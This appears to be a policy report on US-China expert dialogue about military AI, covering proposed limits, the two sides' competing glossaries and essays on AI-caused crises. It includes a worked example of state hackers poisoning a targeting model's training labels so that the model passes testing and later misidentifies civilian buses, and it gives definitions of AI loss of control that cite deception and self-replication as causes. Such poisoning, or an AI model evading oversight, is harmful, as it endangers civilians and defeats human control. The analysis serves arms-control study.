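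Scharre and Horowitz found the same problem with a related idea, that militaries might mark autonomous systems with paint, lights or radio signals to show how autonomous they are. They called levels of autonomy "murky", especially for systems with several modes. Some operators have misunderstood their own automated systems and caused accidents as a result. A foreign crew would find such systems even harder to understand, and CNAS warned that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

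The scale also leaves out the weapon's target. A fully automated gun that can hit only missiles over open sea threatens few civilians, while software that only recommends bombing targets in a city may threaten thousands, even though a person approves each strike. The levels would be more useful inside one navy, which could let crews use the fourth setting in the open ocean during an attack but never near an airliner route. That rule would make accidents less likely without requiring the rival to inspect the gun.

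### Oversight and decision support

A promise of "appropriate" human oversight does not depend on levels, but violations are just as hard to detect. Existing law requires commanders to take precautions to protect civilians but does not expressly require a person to approve every attack. At a CISS event, Professor Gordon argued that AI endangers those precautions, as well as distinction and proportionality, because algorithms may be flawed and data may arrive late. He wanted binding rules to ban fully autonomous weapons and strictly regulate semi-autonomous ones, which is closer to the blanket ban that Fu had set aside.

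A military that accepted these limits would mainly lose time. Taking an extra minute to examine a bombing target may do little harm, but a ship that waits a minute longer to respond to an incoming missile may be lost. This is an argument for setting different requirements for different tasks rather than making a single promise about all AI weapons.

Read literally, Fu's proposed ban on decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk" would cover all existing ones, including programs that sort intelligence reports, because no present software is responsible for anything. The proposal makes more sense if she meant software that gives a commander no warning of uncertainty or likely civilian harm. A violation would then be using a program that presents a doubtful target as certain. No treaty sets such a standard, and each military would have to slow down or redesign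 tools it wants for their speed.

### A worked case of corrupted data

"Off-limits data" combines two ideas. A country might agree not to train weapons on certain data, though neither essay says which. Or it might agree not to tamper with the data its rival uses. Fu worried that if another country contaminated a training dataset, commanders could receive false reconnaissance and deploy their forces wrongly. Allen gave the example of a system that mistakes civilian targets for military ones, or the reverse.

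Imagine that Country A trains software to find missile launchers in satellite images, and a contractor labels the pictures. Hackers from Country B break into the contractor's files and label several hundred photographs of long white buses as launchers. The software learns the false pattern along with the true ones. It performs well in testing because few of the test pictures show such buses, and the hackers have mislabelled those too. Two years later, during a war, it identifies a row of long white buses outside a school as launchers. An officer has thirty seconds to decide and approves the strike.

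A ban would forbid state B from altering or planting data that state A uses to train its weapons, at least where this makes the software confuse civilian and military objects. It would not forbid B from copying the files, which is ordinary spying. Camouflage is harder to classify. If B disguises its launchers as buses and A photographs them, A may mislabel the pictures without any hacking. Armies have always hidden their equipment, and the law generally permits it, so a ban that either side could accept would have to prohibit interference with the data but allow camouflage.

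No treaty on the law of war mentions training data. If B meant A to bomb the buses, a lawyer could argue that B had used A's weapon to attack civilians, but the two-year gap and A's failure to check the target would complicate the case. If B instead taught the software to see its launchers as ambulances, that might come close to perfidy, the crime of pretending to have legal protection in order to kill or capture an enemy. CNAS cites the prohibition of perfidy as a partly self-enforcing rule, because an army that fakes surrender gives its enemy a reason to ignore real surrenders.

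In Allen's example, B gains little by making A bomb buses in B's own cities, though it might gain more if the war were in a third country and the strike disgraced A. But hiding its own launchers from A's software could save them, so B would be much less willing to promise not to do that. A narrow ban on making civilian objects look military may therefore require militaries to give up less than any other restriction on the agenda.

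A could discover the mislabelled buses by comparing the contractor's files with a sealed copy, asking other people to relabel a sample, or testing the software on pictures that the contractor never handled. But these checks wouldn't show that B was responsible, because a careless contractor could make the same mistake. To prove that B did it, A might have to show how the hackers got in and what its weapon had learned, and B would then learn where the software is weak. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the same trade-off in arms control generally, where the openness that proves compliance can also reveal vulnerabilities to the other side.

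Fu suggested that countries also take care of their own data by collecting enough of it lawfully, labeling it accurately and watching for contamination. A country would break such a rule by fielding a weapon trained on poor data. The legal reviews that some states carry out on new weapons could catch this, but outsiders would rarely know. The United States promotes strict reviews but does not publish its own. Good data practice is in each military's interest, so a military that followed the rule would give up little except secrecy about its methods. Its leaders might still hesitate to teach those methods to a rival, because the rival's weapons would then work better.

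### What became of the proposals

Norm-building was the only item that required neither military to give anything up, and both chairs wanted their governments to start on it soon. Allen argued that most AI weapons were still immature, and that agreement would become harder once armed forces depended on them. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that both countries have already integrated AI widely into their weapons and support systems. If Allen was right, agreeing on off-limits targets is harder now than when he and Fu proposed discussing them.

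Experts kept some of these ideas but changed them. In December 2021, *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*, an essay by the CISS researcher Zhu (2021) on how China and the United States might deal with the militarisation of AI, again called for restraint in developing, deploying and using AI weapons. Scholars had by then proposed several ways to classify and grade the weapons. According to Zhu, these proposals generally included bans on machines that can evolve by themselves and attack people on their own, and on the use of AI in nuclear weapons. The bans were more specific than anything in the 2020 affirmations, which do not mention nuclear weapons. Zhu also used the agreed principle of restraint to criticise Washington, which he accused of putting AI into aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs, and held up China's own nuclear caution as an example.

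The five levels faded from discussion, but several members of the dialogue returned to the underlying problem in replies to Melanie Sisson, an American participant who proposed a way of ranking possible AI crises in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Sun Chenghao of CISS answered that countries should set human control by task. He said a person should approve or be able to stop nuclear and lethal targeting decisions, while some surveillance and supply systems could eventually run on their own. Setting control by task handles the ship's gun better than the five-level scale does, because it starts from what the weapon is doing. Sun also warned that in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval, with little real chance to intervene. Kahl, who stressed how hard it is to tell AI-equipped platforms from others, suggested requiring a person to authorise any use of weapons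 when the two countries' forces meet in peacetime.

Proposals for off-limits uses also reappeared as "red lines". Sun wanted China, the United States and other powers to agree on categories of military AI that are strictly off limits, but did not list them. In the same exchange, Xiao Qian used the term differently, for sensitive areas in which China and the United States should not expect to cooperate. By 2026 Sun was suggesting that the two countries extend human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and that Track II groups begin by working out which ones.

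Xiao told the Brookings Institution webinar in 2025 that the experts had "explored" training data and target identification, but she announced no agreed limits on either. Qi lists flawed training data among the things that could mislead leaders in a crisis. Chinese and European experts in a separate dialogue also counted data poisoning among the technical risks of military AI, according to CISS's interim report, *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026).

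As far as public documents show, neither government has adopted an off-limits target, an AI-free zone, a ban on corrupting data or the Chinese scale. The closest official match is the US requirement for human judgment over the use of force, but the Pentagon issued that directive in 2012, seven years before the dialogue began, so the experts cannot have inspired it. In official papers, China asks major powers to be prudent and to keep military AI under human control. This resembles what the teams affirmed, but it is so general that it could have come from many sources. Both governments have accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a limit that neither essay proposed.

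They are reluctant because each side fears that limiting its own capability would give its adversary an advantage. Magnier reported this fear in *Nuclear weapons and poison pills*, before the first official talks on AI, and Qi writes that neither side is willing to concede ground in military AI. American proposals have adapted to this. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) aims to prevent accidents without "unrealistic constraints" on military innovation. The two sides are more likely to accept such measures than no-go areas, largely because each military can keep what it has.

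## The parallel US and Chinese glossaries

In August 2024 a team of American experts and a team of Chinese experts published separate glossaries of the same terms. Neither glossary contains a jointly agreed definition. Both teams have since added terms for the risks of advanced AI.

### From one text to two

Kahl told a 2025 Brookings Institution webinar that the participants noticed early on that they could not understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions. Dong Ting told the webinar that she ran into a similar problem when she joined in 2023. Everyone agreed on the need to manage the risks of AI, she said, but the discussion kept coming back to which risks they meant. Some were familiar cybersecurity problems that AI had made worse, and she wanted to know which were new.

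The teams first planned a single text. In September 2023 the working group agreed to settle the principles of a "joint glossary" and then publish it, according to CISS. At the Munich round in February 2024, the experts discussed their first six terms: weapons systems, autonomous weapons systems, unmanned systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and the pair "autonomy and automation". By then the teams were comparing the definitions that their own governments' agencies had published, and no longer tried to agree on a shared definition for each term, which the Brookings Institution called the "lowest common denominator".

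The reliance on official texts probably explains the change. A government's definition of an autonomous weapon can be part of its negotiating position at the United Nations, and scholars cannot amend it. Any compromise they wrote would have described neither government's policy. Separate lists were also quicker to produce, since neither team had to accept the other's wording. But neither team comments on the other's definitions, so readers have to find the disagreements themselves.

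### How the experts compiled the lists

CISS experts proposed 64 terms and Brookings experts 42. In its interim report of April 2024, CISS said that 25 of the terms had achieved "joint interpretation", and Xiao and Zhu wrote that month of a "consensus on 25 terms". The published lists share only their 26 headings, which are in the same order and the same five groups, from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines. The consensus was therefore probably about which terms to define, although both phrases suggest shared definitions.

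Each team then filled in the headings, mostly from its own country's documents. The Brookings Institution's glossary (2024) takes most of its military terms from the Defense Department's dictionary, doctrine and directives, and many of its technical terms from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. The Chinese team, whose fourteen members included two retired senior colonels, used the People's Liberation Army's dictionary of military terms, a military encyclopaedia, national technical standards and a Chinese paper for the UN. It published its glossary as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (Tsinghua CISS, 2024).

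Neither list is official. The American experts state that none of their definitions is authoritative and that government policy will supersede them. Where they had no official definition to quote, both teams borrowed one or wrote their own, so readers have to check the footnotes to learn whether an entry reflects a government's policy or a scholar's opinion. The table gives five entries in shortened form, with their sources.

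| Term | American definition | American source | Chinese definition | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon system | Selects and attacks targets by itself once activated, even if an operator can override it | Defense Department Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No single definition; divides these weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" | China's working paper for UN talks (2022) |
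| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions, enough information to judge legality, and proper design, testing and training | Think-tank primer (2015) | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying the target | The working group's own understanding |
| Unmanned system | An electro-mechanical system with no operator aboard, excluding missiles, rockets and artillery | NIST (2004) | Almost the same, without the exclusion | None given |
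| Artificial intelligence | The ability of machines to do tasks that normally require human intelligence | Defense Department AI strategy (2018) | Theories, methods, technologies and systems that use computers to simulate and extend human intelligence | White paper on AI standardisation (2018) |
| Transparency | How much information people can get about an AI system | NIST draft risk framework (2022) | People can understand how a system works, but transparency must not harm national interests | None given |

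### Autonomous weapons

The American definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can select and attack targets without an operator's approval, even if an operator can override it.

The Chinese team has an entry for autonomous weapons too, but most of it is an argument about how to regulate them. It quotes a working paper that China submitted in 2022 to UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. China argued there that a weapon with some autonomous functions does not necessarily kill indiscriminately, and that a general ban could weaken countries' legitimate defences. It proposed to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. According to the paper, an unacceptable weapon should have at least these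 five traits:

- **Lethality.** It carries enough force to kill.
- **Full autonomy.** No person intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- **Irreversibility.** Nobody can stop it once it is active.
- **Indiscriminate killing.** It carries out its lethal task whatever the conditions, the situation or the target.
- **Evolution.** It learns from its surroundings and expands its own functions in ways that people cannot predict.

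An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must remain under human control, allow people to intervene at any time and comply with the law of war.

A hypothetical small drone circles above a coast for two hours and listens for radar signals. It carries a list of enemy radar types, and when it detects one of them, it dives and explodes. The crew that launched it can call it off by radio but does not approve the target. The software does not learn during the flight.

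Under the American definition, this drone is an autonomous weapon because it chooses the radar and attacks it without waiting for the crew. It does not meet the Chinese definition of an unacceptable weapon because, although it can kill, the crew can intervene and stop it, it attacks only the radars on its list, and its behaviour does not evolve. China would probably class it as acceptable, provided the crew used it lawfully.

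If the enemy jams the radio link, the crew can no longer call the drone off. It then has three of China's five traits: lethality, full autonomy and irreversibility. It still attacks only listed radars and does not learn, so it falls outside the unacceptable category if a weapon must have all five traits, which is the most natural reading. But it also falls outside the acceptable category, because nobody can intervene. The Chinese text contains no guidance on weapons that fit neither category. The jamming does not change the drone's classification under the American glossary.

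If the two governments promised to keep "autonomous weapons" away from each other's warships, an American officer would assume the promise covered this drone, while a Chinese officer might believe it covered only unacceptable weapons. China could then fly the drone near an American ship in good faith, and the United States would see a violation. Negotiators who had compared the two glossaries could avoid this by describing the drone in the agreement instead of using the disputed term.

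The US definition is broader, but that does not by itself make the United States more restrictive. Directive 3000.09 sets requirements for autonomous weapons but does not ban them, so the US Navy could use the drone if it met those requirements. China proposes a ban, but on weapons that cannot be stopped and kill regardless of their target, which few armed forces would want. Each country's policy would probably let it keep the drone with its radio link.

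### Human control

"Human control" is harder to compare because each team uses several terms for it. Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The requirement, as the glossary quotes it, does not mention a person approving each target.

The American team took its definition of "meaningful human control", a term diplomats and campaigners often use, from a 2015 CNAS primer by Horowitz and Scharre. Under this definition, operators must make informed and conscious decisions about using weapons, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the action is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained.

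The Chinese team notes that "meaningful human control" is a term developed by scholars, not an official military term. The team takes it to mean that people, not sensors and software alone, must confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes.

The radar-hunting drone could meet the American definition if a well-trained crew knew which radars were in the area, understood how the drone behaved and made an informed decision to launch it. It would fail the Chinese definition because nobody confirms the target before the drone dives. The Chinese definition is stricter here, even though China's category of unacceptable weapons is so narrow. It is looser when an officer approves three prompts in ten seconds without understanding any of them, because the officer has confirmed every step but has not made an informed decision.

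Elsewhere the Chinese glossary treats "human control" as another name for controllability, which requires that people be able to supervise an AI system, intervene in what it does and shut it down, and that a human bear final responsibility. The drone might meet this standard if its crew could call it off. A Chinese official could therefore say truthfully that the drone was under human control, while a Chinese scholar could say that it was not under meaningful human control.

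In 2025 the American team added its own entry for "AI controllability", which it defines as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output. The ability to switch off a misbehaving system comes under a separate entry, "AI governability", which the team adapted from the Pentagon's ethical principles. If the two governments agreed that military AI must be "controllable", China could take this to include an off switch, while an American lawyer could argue that it did not.

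Translation makes this more confusing. In the Chinese-language edition, Tsinghua CISS quotes China's aim that autonomous weapons be *kekong* ("controllable"), but the English edition uses "manageable" in the same passage. A Chinese reader could connect the passage with the entry on controllability at once, but an English reader would have little reason to do so.

### Where the vocabularies fit badly

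Some other differences come from small exclusions. The two definitions of an unmanned system are so similar that the Chinese one probably derives from the NIST text, directly or through a translation. But the American version excludes missiles, and the Chinese version does not mention them. This matters for weapons like the radar-hunting drone, which flies like an aircraft and ends its flight like a missile. The American team also has trouble with the distinction, and admits in a footnote that the Defense Department defines a guided missile as an unmanned vehicle.

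Lethality, another of the first six terms, depends on intention in the American text and on capability in the Chinese one. The American team defines lethal weapons as those designed to cause permanent damage and, quite likely, deaths. Among China's five traits, lethality means that the weapon carries something powerful enough to kill. A gun that fires heavy rubber bullets to disperse a crowd is non-lethal under the American definition because of its purpose, but it might be lethal under the Chinese one because it could kill at close range.

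The Chinese team defines "human-machine interaction" much more broadly than the American team. The American entry covers operators using unmanned systems to carry out a mission, while the Chinese entry covers any exchange between people and computers, including speech recognition and virtual reality. An American proposing rules for human-machine interaction would be thinking about drone crews, but a Chinese colleague might expect the rules to cover office software too.

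The shared headings also show where one side has no equivalent concept. American doctrine uses "decision point" for a time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The Chinese team gives only a similar concept, "decision-making", the process in which a commander receives an order, works out the superior's intentions, assesses the situation and decides what the troops should do. Translating one term as the other would confuse an expected moment with a process.

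The Chinese team covers "chain of decision" more fully than the American team does. It defines six steps, from identifying a target to ending or restarting a task, and describes the AI system as identifying and confirming targets. Under the same heading, the American team gives general targeting terms from military doctrine, such as "positive identification". It does not define task termination or task reset, although both appear in the heading.

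Chinese experts seem to have described a decision process built around AI, while the Americans described one that predates AI. The difference may only reflect their sources, since much of the American entry comes from a 2013 targeting manual. In the Chinese entry for "target confirmation", the AI system confirms the target, but in the entry for "meaningful human control", people do. The two entries are consistent if the software checks first and a person then checks its work, but the glossary does not specify this order.

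The teams define autonomy and automation in fairly similar ways. Both use automation for narrower or predetermined operations, and autonomy for systems that pursue a goal in complex or unstructured surroundings. They disagree mainly about intelligence. The American team's entry for "intelligent weapons" defines only intelligence in unmanned systems, which it treats as a form of autonomous capability. The Chinese team's definition, compiled from two decades of Chinese scholarship, describes weapons that use AI, sensors and automation to gain some autonomous abilities, and adds that people should remain able to intervene. The word "should" makes this last part a requirement, and a weapon that didn't meet it would presumably still count as intelligent.

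### Terms for the risks of AI

At the February 2025 round in Munich, the two sides proposed 20 terms related to AI risk, and each then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). The American team added its nine definitions to the Brookings glossary on 15 March, and CISS posted its report a week later.

Some of the American definitions are surprisingly demanding. A catastrophic risk is defined as the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least a fifth of a country's population, or immediately make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A fifth is almost 70 million people in the United States and about 280 million in China. If terrorists used AI to create a disease that killed ten million Americans but left the infrastructure intact, it would not qualify. The team cites a book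 about US defence planning in the 1960s, when officials used similar figures to work out how much nuclear damage would deter the Soviet Union. Thresholds from that period seem badly suited to accidents and terrorism, which governments would want to discuss long before the harm reached such a scale.

The American definition of existential risk applies the same percentages to the whole world. Philosophers usually reserve the term for events that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. An event could meet the American definition even if most people survived unharmed and civilisation could recover.

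The American team also defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", which can take two forms. In the first, a technical failure sets off a chain reaction that governments cannot stop quickly. In the second, a government uses a military AI system and its leaders can no longer tell which of their own actions would escalate the conflict, or whether the enemy escalated on purpose. This second form can occur even if the software works perfectly.

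The third Chinese terminology report, Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, covers a single term, "loss of control". Li Qiang, a specialist in military law on the working group, wrote the report, which is dated 28 December 2025. Tsinghua CISS posted it on 20 January 2026. The same day, the American team added one entry to its glossary, almost certainly its own definition of loss of control.

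Li writes that Chinese literature had no established definition of "loss of control" for AI. He therefore started from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which describes a system that suddenly becomes far more intelligent, copies itself, becomes self-aware and might compete with humans for control. Under his own, much plainer definition, control is lost when either an AI system does not operate according to the objectives people intended or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American definition covers only cases where people cannot direct or oversee the system, and it mentions deception and self-replication as possible causes.

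The Chinese definition is considerably broader because of the word "or". If a software fault sent a naval supply drone towards the wrong island and its crew turned it round within a minute, the incident would be a loss of control under the Chinese definition, because the drone did not do what people intended, but not under the American one, because the crew could direct it throughout. If the governments agreed to notify each other of every loss of control, the Chinese definition would require notifications much more often.

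Li's report also quotes the Chinese framework on another kind of loss of control, in which extremists use AI to learn how to build nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In this case governments have lost control of dangerous knowledge, though the AI may obey its user completely. An American would normally call this misuse, so when a Chinese speaker warns of "loss of control", an interpreter may need to ask whether the speaker fears that an AI will disobey its users or that terrorists will learn from it how to build weapons.

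Li also suggests taking two tests from international law for whether a state controls an armed group and applying them with an AI system in place of the group. A state has "overall control" if it supports the group, for example with money or training, and also organises, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular act.

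Under this analogy, a navy might try to deny responsibility for an attack by its own drone. If the navy planned the mission and the drone attacked a fishing boat that nobody had ordered it to attack, the navy would have had overall control but perhaps not effective control. It can be unfair to blame a state for everything an armed group does, because the group's members make their own choices, but a navy that fields unreliable software has a much weaker excuse.

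### Earlier glossaries

In 2008 the US National Academies and a group of Chinese arms-control scientists published a bilingual glossary of nuclear security terms, which mainly helped specialists and interpreters find equivalents in the other language. By then the two countries had decades of technical writing on nuclear weapons to draw on, whereas the vocabulary of military AI is much less settled.

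The EastWest Institute, an American think tank that closed in 2021, ran a more ambitious project with Moscow State University. In 2011 American and Russian experts published agreed definitions of 20 cybersecurity terms, including "cyber war" and "cyber attack", and they later doubled the number. The two governments set up emergency communication links for cyber incidents in 2013, but this does not show that the glossary influenced them. They also continued to argue at the UN about what they were trying to secure. Russia preferred the term "information security", which can include control over what people read, while the United States wanted to limit the discussion to networks and data.

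The five nuclear powers' glossary, which Xiao cited as an encouragement, had the advantage of being written by governments. China coordinated the work, which produced a first edition in 2015 and a new version in 2022. Yet the glossary did not stop Russia from suspending New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023.

Allies can agree on more. The European Union and the United States published an official list of 65 AI terms in May 2023, with each side's interpretation as well as shared definitions, according to AmCham Norway. But they left out any term that legislators on either side were still defining, to avoid interfering, according to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. The council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence Second Edition* added 13 terms and amended 24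 after the two sides invited comments.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams instead included the terms their governments dispute most, and gave up shared definitions to do so. This was probably the better choice for rivals, since a joint list that left out autonomous weapons would have been of little use in a dialogue about them.

### Value and official use

The glossaries are most useful as a warning that "autonomous weapon", "controllable" and "loss of control" can mean different things to the two sides. A diplomat who has read both can ask for a fuller description before agreeing to anything, and an interpreter will know to explain "decision point" as well as translate it.

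The glossaries are not binding, and they can preserve ambiguity as well as expose it. The Chinese team quoted China's two categories without asking which one the jammed drone belongs to, so its glossary repeats an official position that is still unresolved. The American team likewise included "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining what level is appropriate. Scholars in a private meeting are well placed to press each other on such questions, but if they did, the published text does not include the answers.

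Officials could easily have seen the glossaries, since both think tanks reported to their governments, but this does not show that they used them. Andrew Forrest claimed at the webinar that the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons came from "the publication of a common glossary", though neither 2024 glossary has an entry on nuclear command or the decision to launch.

The glossary's influence is difficult to detect because the experts copied many definitions from their governments, so a later official text that matches it may only repeat earlier policy. An official citing the glossary would be better evidence, as would a negotiator replacing a disputed term with a description because of it. Definitions the experts wrote themselves, such as those of "loss of control", would also be easier to trace if either government adopted their wording.

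## The joint papers on AI-caused crises and non-state misuse

In two collections of short essays on the Brookings website, members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue discussed what governments should do about the dangers that the glossaries only define. An American participant wrote the opening essay in each collection, and members of both delegations replied. Sisson opened the first, on crises that military AI might cause. It had appeared by 18 November 2025, two days after the Dubai round ended, when CISS reposted Xiao Qian's reply. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors* opened the second, which Brookings dates to 29 January 2026, about two weeks before the delegations met in Munich.

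These papers are joint only in that American and Chinese authors each wrote parts of them. The authors gave their own views, and nobody signed a common text. An idea has support from both sides only where authors from both countries argued for it.

### A crisis in four phases

Sisson wants the two governments to protect civilians through "governance", which makes AI-caused crises less likely, and "preparedness", which limits the harm from those that happen anyway. For both, the governments need a common description of how a crisis unfolds. Hers has four stages: something sets off the crisis (initiation), a military platform does something (action), people or property suffer (effect), and the harmed state reacts (response).

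A crisis can start from one of three kinds of technical failure:

- an error in the AI model that engineers can identify
- an error they cannot identify, because the model is opaque or the AI is itself malicious
- an accidental distortion of a signal by natural causes, on Earth or in space

A crisis can also start from a government's use of AI. Sisson separates disruption, such as corrupting or flooding a system's data, from destruction by cyber or physical attack. Each can be intentional, or it can be accidental or unauthorised, which makes four kinds of use.

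Suppose an armed American drone boat is following a Chinese frigate through disputed waters at night, with orders to stay a kilometre away. (The nationalities could equally be reversed.) Heavy rain distorts the boat's radar, and its software mistakes the rain for a ship about to hit it. The boat swerves towards the frigate at full speed, runs over a fishing boat between them and kills three people. The frigate destroys the drone boat with its gun, and China sends its own drone boats to drive off a second American one nearby.

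In Sisson's terms, the rain is the initiation, the swerve is the action, the deaths are the effect, and the gunfire and the Chinese boats are the response. She warns that using AI in the response creates new chances for failure or provocation. For example, if one of the Chinese boats also misreads the rain, a second crisis begins during the first.

The frigate's captain sees only what the boat does, so bad weather, a programming error, a hack and an order to attack could all look the same. Xiao's worry that a government might mistake cyber incidents for deliberate attacks applies here too.

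Sisson's list of causes covers technical failures and government decisions, but not a crisis that starts when criminals take over the drone boat. Sun Chenghao suggested sorting risks by who or what starts them, with non-state actors as a separate category. He also argued that crises rarely come from one machine's failure alone, and more often arise because several parties misread one another or someone acts maliciously. In the drone boat example, rain leads to three deaths, but these would lead to war only through human misjudgment.

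### Which dangers to tackle first

Two governments cannot deal with every possible crisis at once, so Sisson offers three ways to rank them. A common one is to multiply a crisis's probability by its seriousness, but the ranking then depends heavily on probabilities that nobody has an accepted way to estimate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each year there is a 1% chance that a drone boat kills three people and a one-in-a-million chance that a faulty warning system starts a nuclear exchange that kills ten million. The expected toll is 0.03 deaths a year from the boat and 10 from the warning system, so the warning system ranks higher. If the chance of the nuclear exchange is instead one in a billion, its expected toll falls to 0.01 deaths a year and the boat ranks higher. Sun thinks such probabilities cannot be calculated yet because there is too little data on real failures of military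 AI.

Governments could instead count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of system might cause a crisis. They would not need probabilities, but they cannot foresee every scenario. The count also depends on how finely an analyst divides the scenarios. The swerving boat could be one scenario, or a dozen if the analyst varies the weather, the place and the victim.

The third method ranks systems by maturity, meaning how soon armed forces could use them. It relies on forecasts of product development, which governments would have to keep revising. Sun thinks it may be the most practical method because it focuses on the technologies closest to deployment, but he worries that it would neglect an immature technology that suddenly became usable. He would deal with mature systems first and keep monitoring the rest.

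Sisson sees no reason to trust one method more than another, and says the model is not meant to prove or predict anything. She wrote it because she found most discussion of the subject either too technical for decision-makers or too abstract to act on. The ranking is probably more useful for structuring a conversation than for its results. If the American team put drone boats first and the Chinese team put nuclear warning systems first, each would have to explain what it feared. Xiao, who is otherwise gloomy about relations between the two countries, called this kind of exercise a constructive place to start.

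### The double-distinguishability problem

Even if the two sides agreed on priorities, they would struggle to check each other's conduct. In his reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl attributes this to a "double-distinguishability problem". Research on past arms control suggests that states find it particularly hard to cooperate over a technology whose military and civilian uses look alike. AI has this problem, since a program that finds weak points in a bank's network could help either the bank's engineers or a military hacker. The second problem is that outsiders can rarely tell which military platforms contain AI, and an overnight software update could make a remotely piloted drone boat autonomous.

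Numerical limits on military AI, like those governments once placed on missiles, would be very hard to verify. In 2021, CNAS compared AI to the internal combustion engine, a general-purpose technology, and contrasted it with discrete technologies such as missiles. If each country promised to field no more than fifty AI-enabled boats, inspectors would have to examine the software on every boat. Kahl warns that both sides may refuse that much openness, especially once AI is in almost every military and civilian system.

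He concludes that the two countries should look for "no-regrets" measures, by which he presumably means steps worth taking even if verifiable limits prove impossible. He suggests eight:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents, sorted by Sisson's three methods
- shared definitions of dangerous actions, including her four kinds of government use
- an exchange of principles and procedures for testing military AI, but not of code
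- advance notice of peacetime exercises with AI-enabled systems such as drone swarms, and a report afterwards on safety lessons
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects
- a promise not to fake or manipulate official communications with AI, and agreed ways to verify texts and voices
- a pledge that a person will authorise any use of weapons in routine peacetime encounters, such as when one navy shadows another
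- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with the other side's NC3

### The measures in the drone incident

Sun proposed his own measures, including logs of AI errors and advance notice of deployments. The table shows where his and Kahl's main proposals would apply in the drone incident.

| Phase | What happens | Measures that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Rain misleads the drone boat's software | Sun's error logs; Kahl's exchange of testing practices |
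| Action | The boat charges towards the frigate | Sun's notice of deployments |
| Effect | Three people in a fishing boat die | Kahl's procedures for reporting unintended effects; shared definitions of accidental and intentional acts |
| Response | The frigate fires and China sends more drones | Kahl's human authorisation and verified messages; Sun's technical checks on whether a failure is genuine |
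| If the crisis spreads | Each side fears for its nuclear forces | Kahl's pledge on NC3 |

Two of Kahl's best-known kinds of measure, notice and human authorisation, would not have prevented the collision. His notice measure covers exercises, and the boat was on patrol. Sun's version might have covered patrols, but a navy would find it harder to accept because it may not want its rival to know where it is patrolling. The rule on human authorisation covers the use of weapons, and the boat did not fire one. An officer on the frigate would have to approve a shot, but might well do so, because an armed boat approaching at full speed is a threat whether or not anybody intended it.

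Sun's logs, which would sort failures by type and impact, could help earlier. For errors nobody understands, regular reports would list cases where a system's decision differed greatly from what people expected, such as a drone misidentifying its target or a missile defence missing an incoming threat. If the boat had already swerved in the rain three times, engineers reading the log could have kept it in port in bad weather.

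The logs would be most useful to the navy that owned the boat, and Sun does not say whether the rival would see them. After the collision, the United States could show China the earlier entries as evidence of an accident. But China would then learn that rain confuses American boats, and it might suspect the Americans of writing the entries afterwards.

Kahl meant the pledge on NC3 to supplement the 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons. Read literally, the pledge bans only the use of AI against NC3. A state could still use human hackers to break into its rival's warning system, and the victim might never find out whether AI had helped them. A promise not to interfere with each other's NC3 by any means would be clearer and would protect both sides better.

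Such a promise would also be harder to keep because nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. Sun points to missiles and bombers that can carry either kind of weapon, and to satellites that relay communications for both kinds of forces. He considers the two often impossible to separate. A navy that jammed a satellite to stop a conventional attack might break the promise without intending to affect nuclear systems.

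Sun has also written about the AI that each country puts into its own nuclear systems. In the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, he calls a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and says both countries should also consider AI's possible benefits. He would divide nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each one, and then look for red lines that both sides could accept. This is slower than making a pledge, but each government would at least know what it was promising.

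### Mistrust and ambition

Xiao's reply to Sisson is mostly about mistrust between the governments. She describes AI competition as a "security dilemma", a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them and cannot be sure what other states intend, so they arm to protect themselves. This makes others feel less safe, the others arm in turn, and everyone ends up less secure. Xiao thinks the two countries can escape only by rebuilding basic trust in small steps, such as exchanging best practices on AI safety and keeping official channels open during a crisis.

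Her account of the problem is lopsided, because she describes American export controls and investment screening in some detail but says nothing specific about China's military AI. She also takes Sisson's remark that nobody can estimate the probability of a crisis as a sign of the security dilemma. But Sisson was writing about how often crises would occur, which is uncertain partly because machines fail in unpredictable ways. If governments trusted each other more, they would be less suspicious of each other's intentions, but they still wouldn't know how often a machine would make a mistake, such as a drone boat misreading rain.

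In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, also a chapter in the June collection, Qi (2026) argues that the problem is worse than a security dilemma. In his view, both countries hope new technology will shift the balance in their favour, so neither is acting only to preserve what it has. They could "win the race but lose security". If he is right, building trust will not be enough, because a government that wants an advantage will keep pursuing it even when it feels safe.

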